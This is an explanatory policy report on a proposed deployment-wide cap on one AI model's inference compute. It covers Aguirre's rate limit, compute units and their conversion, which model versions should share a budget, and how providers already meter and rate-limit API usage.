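# Capping the total inference compute of one AI model across all its deployments

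## What a deployment-wide inference budget is and who has proposed one

A deployment-wide inference budget is a single limit on the total computation used to run one AI model across all its deployments. Inference means running a model to produce outputs after it has been trained. The budget would cover the developer's own products, cloud companies that resell the model, and the developer's internal use. No law sets such a limit. The closest proposals either limit each running system separately or count inference without capping it.

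### How a model answers a request

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated training process sets these weights. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

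Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy it. To run the model, an operator loads a copy of the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs. The largest models need several accelerators per copy. Only chips and electricity physically limit how many copies can run at once. An operator with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times the copies, and all of them are the same model because their weights are identical.

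A model generates an answer one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Software splits the customer's request into tokens and sends them to a copy of the model with spare capacity. The model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. One copy usually handles many customers' requests at the same time. Reasoning models use the same loop, but they generate a long stretch of working, often thousands of tokens, before the part that the customer sees. An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools) has to run the loop again at nearly every step.

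Each of these tokens takes computation, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Compute per token is proportional to the size of the model, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), and comes to about 10^11 FLOP for a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train efficiently. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, so ten billion answers, or ten each for a billion people, use as much compute as training did. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* distinguishes the compute used for one request from the cumulative compute needed to serve all users. A deployment-wide budget limits the cumulative compute.

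### Where one commercial model runs

Inference is more spread out than training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects training at the frontier to need single data centres of 5 gigawatts by 2028, but describes inference as needing a broad network of data centres around the country. To add up the inference of one commercial model, someone would have to look in at least four places:

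- **The developer's own apps and API.** These include chat apps, coding tools and the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The developer often runs them on chips that it rents from a cloud company.
- **Cloud resellers.** Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, for example, and both Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's. A reseller's customer may never deal with the developer at all.
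- **Dedicated and on-premises installations.** Some customers pay for hardware that serves nobody else, or run the model under contract on machines in their own buildings.
- **Internal use.** Developers run their own models to write code, to test other models and to generate training data. No customer receives a bill for any of this.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cover much of this subject in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI firms and regulators. They insist that a large technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage "internal provisions" or by failing to list itself as a customer. But their definition of a compute provider covers firms that rent out hardware for customers to use as they wish, and excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model. The second item on the list is largely such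 a service. Heim and colleagues add that their methods could also help with these services if a regulator wanted to cover them.

Spreading a model across many deployments also divides responsibility for it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model, the company that serves it and the user who sends the queries are generally different parties. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, so there is no fixed list of places where it runs. A deployment-wide budget therefore makes most sense for a model whose weights remain with its developer and a few contractual partners.

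### Why limit the sum

Heim and colleagues supply the basic reason. Inference compute, they argue, tracks the scale and speed of a deployment, that is, how many copies of the model are running and how many tokens per second each produces. If the model is capable enough to cause harm, the risk may then rise with the compute. The relation is simple multiplication:

total compute = number of copies × tokens per second per copy × FLOP per token × seconds

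A limit on each customer does not cap the first of these factors. Suppose a provider allows each customer a million tokens a day, and a million customers use their full allowance. Together they use 10^12 tokens a day, which at 10^11 FLOP per token is 10^23 FLOP. In ten days they use as much compute as a training run of 10^24 FLOP, without any of them exceeding the quota. Another million such customers would double the rate. Similarly, a company can keep each agent within a modest allowance and start ten thousand of them.

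Developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute on each request, but GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that this may reduce the number of copies they can serve at the same time. Under a fixed total budget, the holder would have to choose between running many copies with little compute each and running a few with a lot. Because the budget alone would not determine that choice, it would limit the scale of a deployment much more directly than how hard a task someone could give to one copy.

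### The nearest proposal: Aguirre's speed limit

The closest thing to a published proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes that governments impose two hard caps to help prevent the creation of superintelligence. The first would limit the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model, including training, starting at 10^27 FLOP. The second would limit the rate of computation behind a model's outputs, starting at 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Both would bind the companies that build and host models, not the people who use them.

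Developers would also have to report to a regulator the total FLOP used to train and operate every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, thresholds that are lower than the caps. At first, documented good-faith estimates every quarter would be enough. Later phases would require more, eventually including a cryptographically signed compute figure attached to each output.

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s very roughly with a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s. The cap is a hundred times higher, or something like 100,000 H100s running inference. At 10^11 FLOP per token, the cap would allow a billion tokens a second.

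Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between that output and the previous one. They add that, for a single network running steadily, this is approximately the total speed of the cluster performing the inference. The cap therefore applies to one stream of outputs on one cluster, rather than to a whole deployment. If a developer ran the same model at eight sites, each at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, every site would be at half the cap, but their combined rate would be four times the cap.

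However, the strictest of Aguirre's risk tiers prohibits "any model" that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s in inference, which a regulator could read as covering all copies of the model at once. The reporting duty comes even closer to a deployment-wide budget, because it covers the total FLOP used in operating a model, which is the figure such a budget would need. But in the worked example of how a country might implement the scheme, the custodian of the hardware reports the total computation performed on it. The example does not require the custodian to split that total by model, or anyone to add up one model's share across custodians.

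The purpose of the scheme may explain the gap. Aguirre wants the rate limit to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and describes it as applying to an AI system made up of "connected neural networks and other software". Copies that exchange results and work on one problem arguably form such a system, wherever they run, but a million unrelated chatbot conversations do not. On the narrow reading, the cap would apply to a coordinated group of agents but not to the same number of agents working for separate customers, while a deployment-wide budget would cover both.

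### Limits that resemble it

Several existing or proposed limits use similar numbers and are easy to confuse with a deployment-wide budget.

The most familiar kind of limit is the per-customer rate limit, such as a maximum number of tokens per minute for each account. It protects the provider's capacity but does not limit the number of accounts. A single user can also evade it. Ansari lists the "Sybil" attack, in which one person spreads queries over many false identities, among the threats to inference governance. Spreading queries this way does not evade a summed budget, which counts them regardless of which account sends them.

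A cap on cluster size limits how much hardware can be in one place. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, was milder and only required reporting for computing sites with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre's cap uses the same number, but the order's threshold applied to a site's capacity, whether or not any model was running there. Limiting the size of each site also does not limit how many sites one model can run on.

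Chip quotas apply to whole countries. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, that would have limited most countries to importing 50,000 advanced GPUs a year each, unless the buyers met strict security conditions. AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, includes a much larger quota. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Such a quota limits the combined inference of all models in a country, but lets chip owners use all their chips for a single model.

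Training thresholds limit the compute used to train a model rather than the compute used to run it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, but would let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would therefore first check whether chips are being used for training or inference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further in favoring inference. One of its options would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, on inference for outside customers, leaving less for research. Both proposals come from people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI, and both treat serving customers as a comparatively safe use of chips. A deployment-wide budget is instead motivated by the worry that a sufficiently capable model becomes dangerous because of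 how much of it is running.

Other proposals would count a model's inference compute to decide which models attract scrutiny, but would not limit it. Caputo suggests adding up all the compute used in a model's development and deployment to decide whether the law should treat it as a frontier model. Cloud companies would watch for customers whose inference compute use exceeds the model's training compute by a set amount, and would report them unless the use was authorised or the customer trusted. Caputo concedes that this monitoring is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, and that it fails if dangerous uses don't need unusual amounts of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also favours a measure that includes inference, arguing that training thresholds alone understate a model's impact.

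In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) borrow the idea of a tradable cap from environmental policy. They are concerned about energy use and about academics and small companies being excluded from a field where the best-funded groups win, not about the reach of any one model.

### What the law requires

Existing rules on AI compute concern training. In September 2026, Ansari compared three regimes: the EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP; Executive Order 14110, which required reports above 10^26 FLOP; and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. None of the three imposes obligations on inference. The EU Act refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks it would be quite a stretch to apply that phrase to models that owe their abilities to reasoning at the time of use.

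This omission matters more as developers rely more on inference to improve performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its users increase inference compute 10,000-fold. Such a model would stay under both numerical thresholds.

California, New York and Illinois have passed newer laws on frontier models, but a developer can comply with them at any volume of use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's act took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

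There was still no single comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress (SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER) as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require a licence before release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has circulated. It would apply to companies that train very large models and also pass a threshold of AI revenue or research spending. Under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

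These bills mainly regulate whether a model may run. Blocking a model in effect sets its inference budget to zero, while approving it sets no limit. A licensing authority could in principle make a compute cap a condition of approval, but Hashim and colleagues describe no such provision.

Research has a similar gap. Ansari's companion study of chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concluded in April that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. In the September paper, Ansari responds by surveying twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, and finds that fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial production. That finding assumes a cooperative company and users of low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

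## Units of compute and what counts as one model

A regulator setting a deployment-wide compute budget would have to choose a unit and decide which running systems count as one model. Four units are in common use. AI companies publish token counts, researchers and lawmakers mostly use FLOP, cloud companies bill by the chip-hour (one accelerator in use for one hour), and electricity meters record energy. All four rise when a model runs more, but there is no fixed rate for converting one to another.

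| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text going into and out of a model | Whoever runs the model; customers, for their own requests | The compute behind a token depends on the model |
| FLOP | Arithmetic | Mostly the developer, by calculation | Operations on short and long numbers count the same |
| Chip-hours | Time for which chips are in use | The data centre's operator, the cloud company and its customer | A chip may do almost nothing in an hour, or run near its maximum |
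| Energy | Electricity | The operator, the power company, or an inspector with a meter | Chips also draw power while they wait |

### What each unit captures

Software that serves a model already counts tokens, since most providers charge by the token. But a token takes more compute in a larger model. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same page can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

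Token counts also don't measure how much a model gets done. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cut the tokens used per attempt on an agent test by nearly half while scoring higher, and the cost per task fell by 58%, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. Under a fixed token budget, its users could attempt almost twice as many tasks.

FLOP are the closest unit to what the cap would limit, but nobody measures them directly in normal operation. The developer can calculate them from the model's design, which outsiders often can't do because developers of closed models rarely publish the number of weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. It suggests re-running parts of a declared workload with software that counts operations, or reading counters built into the chips.

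Chip-hours are much easier for an outsider to verify. Baker and colleagues describe them as a fairly coarse measure, but one that the industry already uses for billing and that has several physical traces. For example, an electricity meter on the unit that feeds each server can show when its chips are active. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can probably use billing records and basic technical data to develop ways to estimate how much compute a customer's workload consumed, and whether it was training or inference, without looking at the customer's code.

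Energy needs the least equipment, since a few standard meters may cover a whole data centre. Converting it into operations is difficult, though. In principle, an inspector multiplies a chip's power draw at each moment by its efficiency at that moment, and adds up the results:

operations = ∫ power (watts) × efficiency (operations per joule) dt

A chip's energy efficiency keeps changing. The chip uses power to do arithmetic, to move data to and from memory and to stay switched on, and the split depends on the workload. Operations per second rise in proportion to its clock speed, but power does not. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. A meter for the whole building also measures the power used by cooling and other equipment, which the inspector has to subtract.

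The same power reading may therefore fit several workloads. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, the readings show that one server did either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, while another did either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator who ran 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A and 100 of B instead, hiding half the operations. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting combinations of declarations that an efficient operator would not have chosen.

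### Estimating compute from the workload

Someone who knows the model and its traffic can use a short formula:

FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token. The factor of 2 accounts for one multiplication and one addition per active weight. A model with 100 billion active parameters thus needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, twice the round figure of 10^11 in the earlier examples.

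Long inputs make this estimate too low. When a language model processes a token, it also compares it with earlier tokens in the conversation, a step called attention. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × preceding tokens operations, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, which has roughly 100 billion parameters, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model after 50,000 tokens, and twenty times as much after a million. Google's Gemini 4 Neon accepts up to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. Many newer designs reduce this compute by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, but an outsider would need to know the design to say by how much.

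Cached input has the opposite effect. Providers often store the intermediate results for text a model has already processed, so that it need not process the text again. This matters most for agents, whose software resends the task history at nearly every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the provider receives about 2.5 million input tokens, but only 100,000 are new. Counting all of them would overstate the compute, excluding attention, about 25-fold. Prices reflect some of the difference. ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro but 1.2 yuan if they are cached, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

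Draft models raise the true figure further. To speed up generation, many providers use a small model to predict the next few tokens and have the large model check them all at once. If the small model proposes four tokens and the large one accepts two, the large model delivers three tokens (the two accepted ones and a replacement for the first rejected one) but does the arithmetic for five. The small model's own computation adds to the total.

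Sparse models contain many groups of weights but send each token through only a few of them, so their compute per token should be calculated from active parameters rather than total parameters. Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model with 3 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Applying the formula to that total gives 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If a sparse model of that size had 100 billion active parameters, the result would be 30 times too high.

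### Estimating compute from the hardware

An inspector who can see the chips but not the traffic can start from the other end:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is the weak point of this estimate. Baker and colleagues put it between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. Without further evidence, a count of chips and hours leaves the amount of arithmetic uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

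Part of the variation is idle time. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some of them sit idle the rest of the day. Memory can also slow a busy chip. To generate one token, a chip has to read all the active weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. At one byte per weight, 100 billion weights fill 100 gigabytes and need two Nvidia H100s, which take about 15 milliseconds to read them. In that time the two chips could do about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, but generating one token for one customer takes only 2 × 10^11, or a third of one percent of that. If the provider generates one token for each of a hundred customers every time the chips read the weights, utilisation rises to about a third.

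Output tokens cost more than input tokens. NDTV Profit reports that Google charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, and Doubao 2.1 Pro has the same five-to-one ratio. The workload formula assigns the same FLOP to both, but a model can process a long input in parallel and must generate its output one token at a time. Output therefore takes more chip time per token, which partly explains its higher price. A limit in chip-hours would weigh heavily on services that generate a lot of output, whereas a limit in FLOP would count input and output tokens equally.

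A chip's peak speed is higher on numbers with fewer bits, and providers often run models on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers because the loss of quality can be small. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 can do about 2.3 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers and close to 10^16 on 4-bit numbers. Aguirre's rough conversion, in which 100 B200s equal 1,000 H100s, therefore holds only if the B200s use shorter numbers than the H100s. If both used 16-bit numbers, matching 1,000 H100s would take more than 400 B200s.

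US export rules adjust for number format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. By that measure, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s in either format. A compute budget could use the same method, but a provider that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve its recorded use while serving the same answers.

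FLOP can also be counted in two ways. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which include each necessary operation once, from hardware FLOP, which also include repeats. The two counts differ mainly in training, where a chip can sometimes recompute an intermediate result faster than it can fetch it from memory. In inference they are equal by default, which makes a compute budget easier to apply. But an operator could still pad its code with useless operations, or overstate how many were repeats, to account for chips that were really doing something else. A rule for inference could require the two counts to match with little effect on honest operators, though the same rule would make chips noticeably less efficient in training.

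### A worked example: 10^20 FLOP/s

If Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s were applied instead to one model across all its deployments, a model with 100 billion active parameters, using 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, could process 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, or about 1.3 × 10^15 in 30 days. Reaching the limit would take 100,000 chips running at a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, or 250,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

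Over 30 days, that comes to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and 180 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 700 watts, the maximum for an H100, the chips alone would use about 126 gigawatt-hours.

The example also shows how much depends on the assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check declared work against chips:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

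If the inspector assumes 50% utilisation and the provider achieves 40%, the declared work accounts for only 200,000 of the 250,000 chips, and an honest provider appears to be hiding something. If the inspector assumes 30%, the same work would account for 333,000 chips, and the provider could run another 83,000 on undeclared work without raising suspicion. Baker and colleagues prefer to err towards a high utilisation figure and to help honest operators reach it.

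In May 2026 Google was processing over 3.2 × 10^15 tokens a month across all its products, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). That is about two and a half times the example's 1.3 × 10^15 tokens a month, and seven times Google's figure a year earlier. ByteDance's total was larger. Its Doubao models handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to Securities Times, or 5.4 × 10^15 in 30 days.

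Google's APIs alone now process about as many tokens as the example allows. By October they were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or 5.3 × 10^8 a second (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), up from about 22 billion a minute in July (Google, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). If Google's company-wide total has grown as fast as its API traffic since May, it passed 5 × 10^15 tokens a month in October.

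These totals cover several models of different sizes, so converting them to FLOP requires knowing each model's share. If the average token on Google's APIs came from a model with 10 billion active parameters, the APIs' traffic would use only about a tenth of the limit, even if one model had handled all of it.

Google counts tokens by model. On its *Q4 earnings call*, it said that Gemini 3 Pro had on average processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. NDTV Profit reports that Gemini 4 Neon processed over 100 trillion tokens through Google's APIs within two weeks of its launch in November. That is about 8 × 10^7 tokens a second, a sixth of the rate in the example, and it excludes use in Google's own apps. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a single model of the assumed size would therefore probably not have stopped Neon's launch, but a popular model could soon reach that limit at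 recent growth rates.

### Which versions share a budget

Developers rarely sell one unchanging set of weights. They release updates, and both they and their customers fine-tune models by training them a little further on chosen examples. Developers also compress copies by storing each weight in fewer bits, and distil large models by training smaller ones on the large models' outputs.

The narrowest definition of a model is one exact set of weights. This is easy to check because a cryptographic fingerprint can identify the file. But even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so a developer close to its limit could release the result as a new model and restart its compute count at zero.

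Existing usage counts already treat an updated version as a separate model. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on October 17. The update processed 33.6 trillion tokens in its first full week on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. In the last full week of November, the update ranked first on OpenRouter with 100 trillion tokens and the original ranked third with 13.5 trillion, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). If each version had its own weekly limit of 100 trillion tokens, DeepSeek would have stayed within both limits even though the two versions together used 113.5 trillion.

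Aguirre starts from a much broader definition. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human define the "compute causal graph" of an output as all the computations whose results, if changed, could have changed that output. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back. It stops only where a human has made a significant change to the input. A regulator unsure whether an earlier computation had an effect would assume that it did.

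The simplest case is a compressed copy, whose graph contains all the training of the original plus a little conversion work. It behaves much like the original, so there seems to be little reason to give it a separate budget.

For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre adds the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing its data to the original model's training compute. If the original took 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuning 10^23, the total is 1.001 × 10^26. The two models share nearly all their training compute, which is a good reason to put them in one budget. But a model's graph includes only the computation that led to it, so if two customers fine-tune the same original, neither of the resulting models appears in the other's graph. To limit their combined use, a regulator would need an extra rule, for instance that models with a common ancestor share a budget.

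That rule soon covers too many models. An update that starts from the old weights clearly counts as the same model as the old version. But a successor trained from scratch may well have the old model in its graph too, because developers use their current models to write and select training data for the next ones. Aguirre does not say how much a human would have to change such data to remove the old model from the graph.

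Distillation extends the family beyond one company. Aguirre counts the training of both the small model and the large one it was distilled from. This makes sense as a way to stop a developer from hiding a huge training run behind a small final model, but it has odd results for a usage budget. If a rival trains its own model on answers bought through an API, the two companies' models share an ancestor, and the rival's customers could use up the first company's allowance. A distilled model small enough for a phone would draw on the same budget as the most capable model in the family. And since so much text on the web now comes from AI systems, almost any new model could have a few popular older ones in its graph.

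Under one of Aguirre's exclusions, if a developer trains several models and people choose which to keep, the discarded ones don't count toward the graph. If a program makes the choice, the definition seems to include them, because a different score for one of them could have changed the outcome. By the same logic, if a service generates a hundred answers and software picks the best, all hundred would belong to the graph of the answer the customer sees. The graph would probably also include a draft model's rejected guesses.

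The graph also can't simply replace a meter. Aguirre's "output compute" is all the compute in the graph of one output, including the model's training. Summing it over ten billion answers from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would give at least 10^36 FLOP, because the training run would be counted ten billion times. A deployment-wide budget has to count each operation once. Aguirre's rate limit avoids the problem by counting only the compute added between one output and the next.

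A workable definition probably lies between the fingerprint and the full graph. One option is to count a derivative against the original's budget unless its developer has done substantial new training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI use a similar test to decide who counts as a model's provider. A company that modifies someone else's model is treated as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Under a similar rule for inference caps, most fine-tuned and compressed models would share the original's budget.

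But getting a fresh budget would still take little compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third of the training compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is as much as a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allows in just under four days. A developer could do that much further training every month and get a whole new allowance each time.

An alternative to capping each model separately is to set one limit for all the models a developer offers above a certain size or level of ability. Renaming a model or releasing a new version would then not give the developer any more compute. But this would cap a company rather than a model, and a developer could stay within the limit by withdrawing an old, safe model to make room for a new, riskier one.

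### A total per period or a maximum rate

Regulators could express the same average use as a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s or as a total of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP every 30 days. Under a monthly total, a developer with 2.5 million chips could use the whole allowance in three days, running ten times as many copies as it could at the average rate. Three days may be long enough to cause harm if the worry is a sudden surge of coordinated agents. Aguirre, who is concerned about a runaway, chose a rate.

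A cap on the rate of compute is also easier to guarantee through hardware. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, so a model limited to 100,000 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic stays below 10^20 FLOP/s, whatever its logs contain. This would be a crude way to enforce the cap, since at 40% utilisation the model would get less than half of the compute the law allowed.

For ordinary commerce, though, a cap on the rate of compute is wasteful. Demand rises and falls with the working day, and a provider can't save the night's unused allowance for the morning. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, a provider that stays under a maximum rate will serve only half as much in a month as one with the equivalent total. A total also suits the way companies keep accounts, because sellers can report their use at the end of a day or a month. Under a shared maximum rate, each seller must know within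 seconds how much compute the others are using.

A rate cap must specify an averaging period, because a model's compute use varies from moment to moment. Capping the average rate over a month is equivalent to capping the monthly total. A regulator could combine a long period with a short one, for example by allowing 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days but no more than 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s on average in any hour. The provider could then handle a busy morning at three times the monthly average, but would take at least ten days to use up the month's allowance.

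## How model providers count and limit usage

Model providers already limit each customer's usage per month and per minute, partly to prevent abuse and accidental overspending. The software that enforces these limits would probably also do most of the counting for a compute budget covering all of a model's deployments.

### One request through the meter

A customer's program sends each request with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account. The provider uses the key to look up the account's limits. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, not for individual users. Google sets Gemini API limits per project.

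The provider then checks the account's quota, before the length of the answer is known. According to its *Rate limits*, Anthropic estimates the input at the start, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output tokens as they appear. OpenAI uses the larger of the maximum answer length the customer has set and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. A customer who allows 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500 may therefore use up 10,000 tokens of quota. Failed requests also count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so a customer can use up quota when the model has done little or no work.

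The usage record returned with the answer is more precise. According to Ansari, Anthropic's record lists separate counts for new input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output, and shows how much of the output was reasoning. OpenAI and Google return similar records.

The provider bills each category at its own price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens, $1 if they are cached, and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 tokens of task history, 90,000 of them cached, and the model generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer:

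90,000 × $1/million + 10,000 × $10/million + 5,000 × $50/million = $0.09 + $0.10 + $0.25 = $0.44

Of this, 20 cents pays for reasoning that the customer can't read in full.

The usage record is a better guide to compute than the bill, because the price of the same tokens can vary fourfold. OpenAI halves its prices for batch jobs, which can wait, and doubles them for fast mode. But the record still lacks some of the information needed to estimate compute, such as the number of active parameters and the work done by any draft model. Ansari considered including draft-model accounting in the September survey of governance mechanisms but dropped it after finding no provider that offered it and at most one academic source.

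When a customer uses up a per-minute quota, the provider rejects further requests with a 429 error, which usually includes the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic returns the same error, without a waiting time, to customers who reach their monthly spending cap, and they lose access until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic raises their limit. Much the same would happen if a model used up a compute budget covering all its deployments, except that every customer would lose access at once.

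### How a rate limiter works

Anthropic uses a common method called a token bucket. The limiter keeps a counter for each customer, which rises at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. Each request subtracts its tokens from the counter, and the limiter refuses any request that the counter can't cover. The most a customer can use in a given time is therefore:

maximum use = size of the bucket + refill rate × time

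Under a limit of 4 million tokens a minute, the bucket refills by about 67,000 tokens a second. If the bucket holds a full minute's allowance, a customer who has been idle can use 8 million tokens in the first minute and 4 million in each minute after that. A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. For example, Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

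Both companies also limit how fast a customer's use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace it takes about 85 minutes to grow tenfold, so this kind of limit would delay a sudden surge of agents by only an hour or two.

The published limits depend on the customer's tier, which usually rises with spending:

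| Provider | Lowest standard paid tier | Highest standard tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 500,000 uncached input and 100,000 output tokens a minute; $500 a month | 4 million uncached input and 800,000 output tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 1 million tokens a minute | 40 million tokens a minute |
| Google, Gemini API (spending limits) | $10 per ten minutes; billing cap of $250 | $200 per ten minutes; billing cap of $20,000 to over $100,000 |

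These limits are high compared with the caps discussed so far. If 750 customers each used 40 million tokens a minute, they would together reach 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, the rate in the earlier example of a 10^20 FLOP/s limit.

Providers also raise or waive their published limits for some customers. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large customers capacity on top of their rate limits, and Anthropic sets no monthly spending cap for customers with custom terms. Google Cloud automatically moves customers to higher tiers as their spending over the past 30 days grows. A provider with enough chips has good reason to raise a good customer's limit, whereas a deployment-wide budget would have to stay in force no matter how much customers were willing to pay.

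A regulator also couldn't just add up customers' quota use, because providers count tokens toward quotas differently. Anthropic generally doesn't count input read from the cache, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of its input cached can send 10 million a minute. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* counts each output token as ten. One customer's use of one model may also fall under several limits, since Anthropic has separate limits for batch jobs and fast mode.

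Some limits pool usage across model versions or regions. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share a single limit, as do Fable 5 and 5.1, although Fable 5.2 has its own. Ansari adds that Anthropic's US-only and global processing options share one quota. The software can therefore count usage across several versions and regions together, but so far only for one customer at a time.

### Ansari's ratings

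Ansari assessed the twenty mechanisms from public documentation, mainly the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and surveyed AWS Bedrock less closely. Six of the mechanisms monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated their readiness on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen are rated "currently deployable", which means their technology is already in commercial production. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

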